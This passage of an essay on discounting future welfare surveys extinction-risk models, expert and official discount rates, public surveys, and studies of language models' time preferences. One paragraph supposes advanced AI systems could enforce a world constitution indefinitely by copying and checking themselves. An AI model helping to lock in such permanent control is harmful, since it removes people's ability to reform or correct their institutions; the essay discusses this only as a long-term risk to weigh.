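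Parfit wanted to count such factors directly. He objected that a discount rate for probability misstates our moral view, because in using one we say that later harms matter less when we mean only that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, replies that we use a rate to weigh costs and benefits today, and that this implies nothing about how much they will matter when they come. Similarly, a coin toss that pays £10 or nothing is worth £5 in advance, although nobody will receive £5.

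He allows discounting for an event on two conditions. The analyst's model must leave the event out, so that its probability doesn't depend on the policy. And once the event has happened, the rest of the future must have the same value whichever policy we chose. Suppose one climate policy would give people in a century 100 units of wellbeing and another would give them 60, unless humanity dies out first, which has a 10% chance either way. If X is the value of a future without people, the policies are worth 90 + 0.1X and 54 + 0.1X, so they differ by 36 whatever X is.

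We therefore don't have to decide how good or bad an empty future would be. Mintz-Woo considers this the main advantage of using a rate. Broome would rather list every scenario with its value and probability, so that everyone can see what the analyst has assumed. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal but thinks it is rarely feasible.

His conditions also cover events other than extinction, such as our descendants leaving Earth, if today's climate policy would then no longer matter to them. But a plague that kills a fixed share of the population fails the second condition, because it does more harm if an earlier policy has made the population larger.

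The second condition is easy to assume but hard to check. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives less weight to later years because the present era might end, perhaps in nuclear war. It assumes that faster science would make no difference to how well people live after the era ends. If faster science could make the next era better or worse, applying a discount rate would leave out one of the most important effects of faster science.

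### Why removing a high risk may gain little

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make preventing extinction especially valuable, although people who think the risk is high usually conclude that it does. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and extinction ends all value.

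If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. With a risk of 20% per century, for instance, that is five centuries' worth. Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but the future it protects is worth only 5v, so the gain is 0.5v, or half the value of a century. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance by only one point, but the future is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v.

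A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Thorstad then relaxes his assumptions by letting each century be better than the last. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and nearly 50,000v. Growth therefore makes prevention more valuable, and much more so for someone who thinks the risk is low.

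If the risk of extinction starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century, forever, would be worth only about 0.56v, where v is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth. That is still a large benefit, but it is far smaller than the astronomical gains that people often claim for reducing extinction risk.

### If the danger passes

The answer changes if risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for N centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards. Surviving this century then brings us closer to a long and safe future. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

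| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The period of danger has to be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

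Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and so soon. Those who think it is high now mostly blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as each of them does now, while risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% to 0.01%.

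He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technologies such as engineered viruses and artificial intelligence. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also be used to push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

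These are good reasons not to count on a safe future. But the expected value of reducing risk can be large even if a safe future is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16v.

A similar disagreement followed *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 forum essay. It assumes that risk will settle at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and calculates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. A commenter replied that civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching a state that is safe almost indefinitely. If the risk in such a state were 1 in 10 million a year, even a 0.1% chance of reaching it would add about 10,000 years to the expected future. The low-risk case dominates this average for the same reason that low interest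 rates dominate Weitzman's.

### The expected-value case for strong longtermism

Even a long future gives us little reason to act if our effects on it soon fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this possibility the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it holds for many decisions. They look for exceptions in persistent states, which the world is likely to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. If we can change which persistent state the world enters, the effect may last as long as the state does.

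They estimate how many lives each $100 would save or add, in expectation, if society spent it in different ways. As a benchmark, they use mosquito nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The other figures depend on how many people they expect to live in the future:

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
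| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The right-hand column assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. On that assumption, only spending on AI beats the nets. The paper treats 10^24 as a cautious estimate, because even a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would add at least 10^32 expected lives.

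The AI figures rest on much weaker evidence than the others. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for estimates like these. They also say that their conclusion depends on how little society was spending on such work when they wrote in 2021.

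Thorstad's model would lower the estimates in every column. With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth only 50 billion lives. Pandemic spending would then do nearly 3,000 times less good than mosquito nets. AI spending would still save about 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as the nets. But that lead could easily disappear if $1 billion bought a little less safety than the authors guess.

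They also argue that even if nothing we could do now would reliably help the far future directly, we could pay for research into what would help, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. These options are valuable as long as later people are likely to use the findings or the money well. But the benefit of an investment can also be lost if a later government takes the fund and spends it on something else.

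### When later events undo what we did

A good change can stop making a difference because something reverses it, or because it would have happened anyway. If a country abolishes a cruel punishment in 2030 but would otherwise have done so in 2045, the reform makes only 15 years' difference, even if it lasts forever. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney includes both possibilities in a model of a philanthropist with $1 million to give away.

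The philanthropist can spend the money on health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on helping humanity survive the next thousand years. Tarsney counts only the benefits of survival that come after those thousand years. He calls an event nullifying if, once it has happened, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived that period. Examples are a later extinction and the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken our place if we had died out.

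If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the grant is therefore

p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the grant raises humanity's chance of surviving the first thousand years, and V(t) is how much better year t is if civilisation exists than if it doesn't. Nullifying events meet Mintz-Woo's conditions, since the grant doesn't affect their probability and makes no difference after one has happened. So Tarsney can treat r as a discount rate without assuming that anyone's wellbeing matters less.

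He chooses cautious values for most of the other parameters. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked only on that for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people will work in that time, so p is 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion. He also assumes that Earth provides 6 billion years of healthy life each year, roughly as it does now.

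In one version of the model, people also start settling other stars after the first thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The number of stars within reach then grows with the cube of time. In the other version, everyone stays on Earth, for at most 500 million years. The table shows how many times as much good the survival grant does as the health grant:

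| Nullifying events per year | People settle other stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the survival grant is better as long as r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but far from certain. If people stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million a year, which he considers extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone be higher than that.

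These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious assumptions. If the grant raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth supported 100 times as much wellbeing as it does now, the survival grant would be better even on Earth as long as r was below 0.6% a year. The model also suggests that the important part of the future may be shorter than people imagine. With space settlement and an r of 1 in 100,000, 99% of the grant's value comes within about a million years after the first thousand, although stars will burn for 100 trillion years.

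Nobody knows r, and Tarsney thinks we should average over its possible values instead of choosing one. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is 1 in 1,000, but gives a 0.1% chance to a future in which people settle the stars and r is 1 in a million. The survival grant's expected good is then about 47,000 times the health grant's. Almost all of the survival grant's expected good comes from the future she considers only 0.1% likely.

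### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even if the philanthropist gives the optimistic future only a one-in-a-million chance, the same averaging implies that the survival grant does 47 times as much good in expectation as the health grant. Yet the health grant would save about 333 lives, while the survival grant would almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of something enormous outweigh any ordinary good. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if one accepts such reasoning, but that on some plausible views of the world the case depends heavily on such tiny probabilities.

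A small probability is less worrying when it comes from making a small contribution to a large effort, as in voting. The grant has only a one in 50 trillion chance of making the difference, but Tarsney estimates that everyone's efforts together could raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. By contrast, if space settlement is impossible, a bet on it will fail however many donors cooperate. The charge of fanaticism is more serious when a choice depends on a remote possibility of this kind.

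One way to resist this conclusion is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that this may only move the problem to bad futures. It seems hard to put a similar limit on how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times as large seems much worse. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, a tiny chance of a galaxy full of suffering could outweigh every good future, and the agent might have to prefer extinction.

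In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney considers a different rule, called stochastic dominance. An option is required only if, for every level of total value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level as the alternative, and for some levels it has a higher chance. If we consider the choice in isolation, a sure year of happy life and a half chance of three years are both permissible, because the sure year is more likely to produce at least one year and the gamble is more likely to produce more than one.

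An agent who is unsure how much wellbeing exists elsewhere in the universe can be required to take a gamble she could otherwise refuse. Tarsney imagines Alice, who must choose between one extra happy year for sure and a half chance of three. Her uncertainty about the wellbeing elsewhere is very wide, with a typical scale of 10,000 happy years and a real chance of much larger amounts. Whatever level of total value we pick, there is some chance that the rest of the universe brings the total to just below it. The gamble then improves the odds of reaching that level by about 1.5 times as much as the sure year does, so Alice has to take it. But she may turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^15 extra years, because it can raise the odds of reaching any level by at most one in a trillion, while the sure year raises the odds of reaching some levels by about 1 in 30,000.

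Oddly, whether Alice may play safe depends on beliefs about distant galaxies, and Tarsney admits that this is counterintuitive at first. The rule separates ordinary risks from fanatical ones without an arbitrary cut-off. But it permits both taking and refusing the fanatical bet, so a philanthropist can't use it to decide which is better.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction prevents all later generations. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept his ethics but question the assumption that the survivors of a smaller catastrophe would rebuild the population to what it would otherwise have been. The argument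 for putting extinction first requires this assumption.

We can compare disasters by dividing the share of lives lost in the long run by the share lost immediately. For extinction, this ratio is 1. If governments already spend their money where it saves the most present lives, an extra dollar does the most long-run good where the ratio is highest. Preventing extinction is then the best use of that dollar only if every other disaster has a ratio below 1.

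Whether it does depends on what determines how many children people have:

- If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population permanently half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
- If land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more to live on and the population recovers. The ratio is below 1, but permanently increasing the supply of resources would then raise the population too.
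- If parents weigh children against income, a shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent raising children costs more. In the authors' calculations, large disasters can then shrink the population further, with a ratio of up to 2.4.

They also give an argument that doesn't need such calculations. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and family sizes stay the same, and the population remains half as large as it would have been. Preventing this war would then be exactly as valuable per life immediately saved as preventing extinction.

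They imagine giving people mosquito nets together with about $40,000 of capital for each life saved, so that the larger population is no poorer per person. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^24 future lives, they calculate that $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times the estimate for pandemic spending, but about a quarter of the estimate for AI.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this literally, because it assumes that their model of family size holds forever. A population that is larger by one person in eight billion must still be larger by that proportion after millions of years, when land, energy or new customs may determine how many people live. Tarsney would count any such change as a nullifying event. This doubt applies less to extinction, because no one would be left whose customs could change. Still, Alexandrie and Eden show that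 anyone who assumes a full recovery after every smaller disaster needs evidence for it.

### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some changes could last as long as extinction without reducing the population. It disputes Nick Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any drastic, permanent loss of humanity's potential. The rule would make sense if every future were either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. The paper considers this unlikely, partly because groups with different values may divide up space, which could give the future almost any value between those extremes.

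In its main example, terrorists could soon use engineered viruses to kill everyone, and governments can remove the risk by forming a powerful world state. The state would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would make the future 5% worse at all later times by suppressing moral and cultural diversity. If a free future is worth 100, the future's expected value is 99 without the world state and 95 with it, but governments following Bostrom's rule would still form it.

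The paper suggests two ways such a loss could become permanent. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against the original. And if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first may keep them. The authors think that one of these changes, or something similar, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They want people to give more attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as what rights to give digital minds or how to divide up space.

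The comparison depends on how long the loss lasts. The world state is worse than a 1% risk of extinction only if its 5% loss affects more than a fifth of the future's expected value, since 5% of a fifth is 1%. If the risk of extinction after this century is 0.1% a year and every year is otherwise equally good, a fifth of that value falls within about the next 220 years. It would therefore be worth accepting a world state to remove a 1% risk of extinction if people could reform it within two centuries, but not if AI systems could preserve it for a thousand years.

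## What weights do people, governments and language models use?

Officials who appraise a dam or a vaccine programme look up a discount rate, and rarely estimate the chance of extinction or ask what they owe their descendants. Economists recommend such rates, finance ministries set them, and people reveal their own when they choose between money or lives at different dates. These rates can differ because some apply to goods, some apply to wellbeing, and some reflect a person's impatience.

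### What experts recommend

For *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked experts to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations. They invited 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 197 replied in 2014. They found only 46 philosophers who write about the subject, of whom 29 replied in 2016 and 2017.

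The survey asked experts for single worldwide figures covering more than 100 years. It asked for the parts of Ramsey's formula, a forecast of the risk-free interest rate, a recommended discount rate for public projects, and the lowest and highest rates each expert could accept. Experts also weighted two grounds for choosing the rate, justice towards future generations and expected financial returns, with percentages that added up to 100%.

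| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0% |
| How fast extra consumption loses value (η) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Share of the decision given to justice | 70% | 80% |
| Recommended discount rate for goods | 2.0% | 2.4% |

If we put the medians into Ramsey's formula, the economists' rate for goods is 0.5 + 1.0 × 1.6 = 2.1%, and the philosophers' is 0 + 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95%. The two groups therefore discount goods at similar rates, but they disagree about how much to discount wellbeing. A year of healthy life 200 years from now gets full weight at the philosophers' δ of 0 and a weight of 0.37 at the economists' δ of 0.5%.

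Economists and philosophers recommended the same rate on average, 2.27%. About 77% of economists and all but one of the philosophers who answered would accept 2%, more than would accept any other rate. But only 11 philosophers recommended a rate, and a real difference between the groups could easily be missed in a sample that small. Several of the other philosophers said they lacked the expertise to give numbers.

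The answers about δ are also harder to interpret than the medians suggest. Zero was the most common answer in both groups, given by 64% of philosophers and 25% of economists, but a few high answers pull the averages up to 0.9% and 1.1%. The experts' comments show that they based their answers on different things. One economist chose 1% as a crude way to give less weight to very long forecasts. One philosopher added up the chances of extinction, of humanity leaving Earth and of people sheltering from the climate altogether. Another estimated the impatience implied by people's behaviour rather than recommending a rate.

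Nesje and colleagues then put each group's typical values of δ and η into DICE, William Nordhaus's climate model. Both sets lead to about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century and an estimated harm of slightly over $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The philosophers' lower δ favours stricter climate policy, but their higher η favours looser policy if later people are richer, so the two differences roughly cancel.

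*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023) is the published version of the study. Economists who disliked the simple formula mostly wanted to extend it to allow for things such as uncertainty or nature becoming scarcer. Philosophers more often wanted to replace it with rights, duties or a rule about sustainability. One philosopher would use a δ of 0% for wrongful harm to future people, such as climate damage, and 3% for everything else. Another would let the discount grow until later wellbeing had lost 99.99% of its weight and then hold it there, so that preventing extinction would still matter a great deal.

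The agreement on climate policy also depends on expected growth. If both groups expected no growth, the formula would reduce to δ, and the discount rate would be 0.5% for the median economist and zero for the median philosopher.

### Britain's official rates

British officials follow the Green Book, the government's guidance on appraising public spending and regulation. HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, *Discounting* (February 2026), still had a discount rate for goods that falls in steps from 3.5% to 2.5%, a schedule that could lead officials to reverse their own plans.

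HM Treasury's starting rate of 3.5% is the sum of two percentage points for growth (2% growth multiplied by an η of 1), half a point for pure time preference and one point for "catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk includes extinction, natural disasters that disrupt a project, and the tendency of projects to pay off most when people are already well off. If it included only extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving each century.

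For effects on health and life, the Treasury leaves out the two percentage points for growth and starts at a rate of 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable to people as they get richer. At these rates, £1,000 of goods in 100 years counts for £51 today, while 1,000 years of healthy life count for 276. So the British government already discounts wellbeing at a lower rate than goods, at least for health.

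If a project's effects last more than 50 years, officials must do a second calculation without the half a percentage point that pure time preference adds to the discount rate, and report both results. This raises the present value of a £1,000 benefit in 100 years from £51 to £77. HM Treasury treats differences of this kind as an estimate of how much wealth pure time preference transfers from future people to us. The standard rates stop at year 125, but the rates for the second calculation continue indefinitely, and they give £1,000 in 200 years a present value of £12.70.

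The Treasury commissioned an independent review of these rates from the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who wrote the expert survey with two others. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommends 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. In October 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says the change gives more weight to long-term environmental, transport and hospital projects. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *UK Budget 2026* (2026), expects it to strengthen the case for long-lived infrastructure.

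This doesn't mean that the government now cares more about future people's wellbeing, because Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%. They lower expected growth to 1.5%, raise η to 1.25 and subtract half a percentage point because extra resources would be especially valuable in a severe economic disaster. The formula then gives 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and other countries' rates. They add another percentage point for the risk that a typical project will bring the smallest benefits when people most need them.

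They recommend a much lower discount rate for projects that work like insurance. Preparing for a pandemic brings its largest benefits when society is doing badly, so they subtract half a percentage point for risk instead of adding a full point, and the rate starts at 1.5%. At their rates, £1,000 in 125 years is worth £45 today if it comes from an ordinary project and £281 if it comes from one that works like insurance. Even someone who accepts pure time preference therefore has a reason to spend more on preventing disasters.

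Freeman and Groom would stop using a fixed discount rate beyond 125 years. Officials would instead have to analyse the effects on welfare directly, much as Parfit and Broome wanted. This seems a clear improvement for problems like nuclear waste, because officials would have to say who might be harmed and how well off those people might be.

But they would also abolish the second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference. They think the government should have one best view of social welfare, and that officials should show undiscounted benefits by date so that people can discuss fairness separately. I think this would hide useful information, because a list of undiscounted benefits doesn't show how much of the final discount comes from δ and how much from wealth or risk. A δ of 0.5% removes 46% of the weight of wellbeing by year 125.

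### America's official rates

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates for federal regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and the higher one reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. If a rule has important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

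A revision in November 2023 replaced both rates with 2% and provided for lower rates for the more distant future. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

Changes in the discount rate have large effects on climate policy. Nesje and colleagues report that when Trump's first administration recalculated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, raising the rate from 3% to 7% made the estimate seven times smaller. New York State used 2% instead of 3%, which raised its estimate from $40 to $125.

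The differences grow with time. The table shows the present value of a benefit worth 1,000 pounds or dollars in 200 years, after inflation. For the standard British rates and the review's rates, it continues the last rate beyond year 125, where officials have no fixed rate to use:

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003, higher rate | 7% | 0.001 |
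| United States, 2003, lower rate | 3% | 2.7 |
| Britain, February 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 4.3 |
| British review, ordinary projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 8.4 |
| Median philosopher | 2.4% | 8.7 |
| Britain, February 2026, without pure time preference | 3%, falling to 1.71% | 12.7 |
| Median economist | 2% | 19 |
| British review, insurance against disasters | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 161 |

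Over this period, the two American rates from 2003 give the benefit values that differ by a factor of about 2,000, so an agency that reports both has hardly narrowed down what the benefit is worth. The median philosopher's rate gives it less than half the value that the median economist's rate does, although the philosophers' median δ is zero. Ranking the two groups' concern for the future by their rates for goods would therefore put them in the wrong order.

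### What the public says about future lives

People's choices about their own money are poor evidence about how much a stranger's future life matters, because they can have good reasons to want money sooner that have nothing to do with the value of a life. A man who pays 20% interest on a credit card should take $100 today over $115 in a year, however much he cares about next year. He may also doubt that he will get the $115, or need the money now for rent.

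In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households. They asked people to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

These answers imply a discount rate of 7.4% a year over the first 25 years but only 3.9% over the whole century. People seem to distinguish sharply between now and 25 years from now, and less sharply between two later dates. They still discount far more than the British government does for health. Under the government's February 2026 rates, saving one person today counts as much as saving 3.6 similar people in 100 years.

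Respondents may have expected later medicine to save the future people anyway, or doubted that a programme could save lives a century later as promised. Someone with either belief could choose the earlier programme while valuing all the lives equally, so the figure of 45 doesn't necessarily measure how much the public thinks future people are worth.

Shane Frederick, who co-wrote the 2002 review of discounting research, found in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) that estimates of how much people discount future lives varied widely with the wording of the question, and that some wordings produced little or no discounting. Asking how many later lives equal one life today, for example, suggests that the answer is more than one. The variation makes me doubt that most people have a settled exchange rate between present and future lives.

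A government that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to decide which survey question to rely on. It could ask people whether either of two certain deaths is worse, one next year and one in a century. This would come closer to measuring δ, because the answers wouldn't depend on expectations about future medicine or broken promises. Asking people to choose between rescue programmes would better show which policy they would support.

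### Time preference in language models

Researchers have recently begun giving language models similar choices, mostly about money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) focused on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of their tests was a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum after a week to about six months.

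Psychologists usually describe the answers with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + k × delay in days), where a higher k means more impatience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days was worth about $43 to them now. The language models had a k below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human figure. At a k of 0.005, the same $100 would be worth about $67 now.

This apparent patience changed when the researchers had the models reason step by step before answering. The 4-billion-parameter model became less patient, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

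A second test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In some of the 960 prompts, the money was needed within one to five years, so only the six-month option could help, however patient the person was. The small Qwen3 model still chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the later reward made almost no difference.

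When the prompt gave no deadline, the same model kept its preference after the researchers swapped the options. So a model can look consistent on a simple choice and still fail to use time sensibly in a plan. Of the 30 models tested, only a few of the more capable ones chose the useful option at least 95% of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines.

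Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the small model's time preference by altering its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, and pushed the activity along it while the model was running. The strongest effective push multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Pushing harder made the model's writing worse. They conclude that developers should control time preference deliberately instead of accepting whatever training produces.

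Instructions can also change how language models weigh near and far rewards. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared the choices several models made when prompted to think about the future with those they made when prompted to think about the present. They call the difference the "manipulability of time orientation". Models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. These models only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The models that handled the prompts correctly also tended to favour the future when they answered as an AI deciding for itself.

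Some of this flexibility is useful in an assistant, because a person saving for a pension and a person facing eviction need different advice about the same $1,000. But the flexibility also makes it hard to say that the model has a discount rate of its own, since much of the rate comes from the person writing the prompt.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred GPT-4o's preferences from its choices between sums of money at different delays. A hyperbolic curve fitted these preferences closely, as it usually does people's. Hyperbolic weights can lead an agent to abandon a long-term plan, as they did the trustees, but choices made at a single moment can't show whether a model would do so.

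### From six months to 200 years

We can't learn much from these money questions about the weight given to the far future, because very different curves can fit the same short delays. For example, the human k of 0.013 gives a reward one year away a weight of 0.17. It would be hard to distinguish this hyperbolic curve from an exponential curve with the same weight at one year using one-year choices alone. At 200 years, the hyperbolic weight is about 0.001 and the exponential weight is about 10^-152.

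Choices at several shorter delays can help show which discount curve fits better over those delays. They can also show whether an agent is impatient or whether its preferences change with the order of the options. But someone whose choices over six months fit a hyperbolic curve perfectly might give everyone born after 2100 the same weight, or no weight at all.

The questions also don't test how much people care about distant generations, because a person who turns down $50 today for $80 in six months gets the $80 themselves, while a benefit in 200 years would go to somebody else. A language model has no living expenses and can't spend the $500,000, so its answers may mostly reflect how people write about investments.

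Researchers could instead ask models to make Cropper's choices between saving lives today and saving lives in 25 or 100 years. They would need to swap the order of the options, change the wording as Frederick did, and state whether anyone else could save the later group. Even then, a model might give every life equal weight in its answers but ignore people in the future when asked to plan a flood defence.
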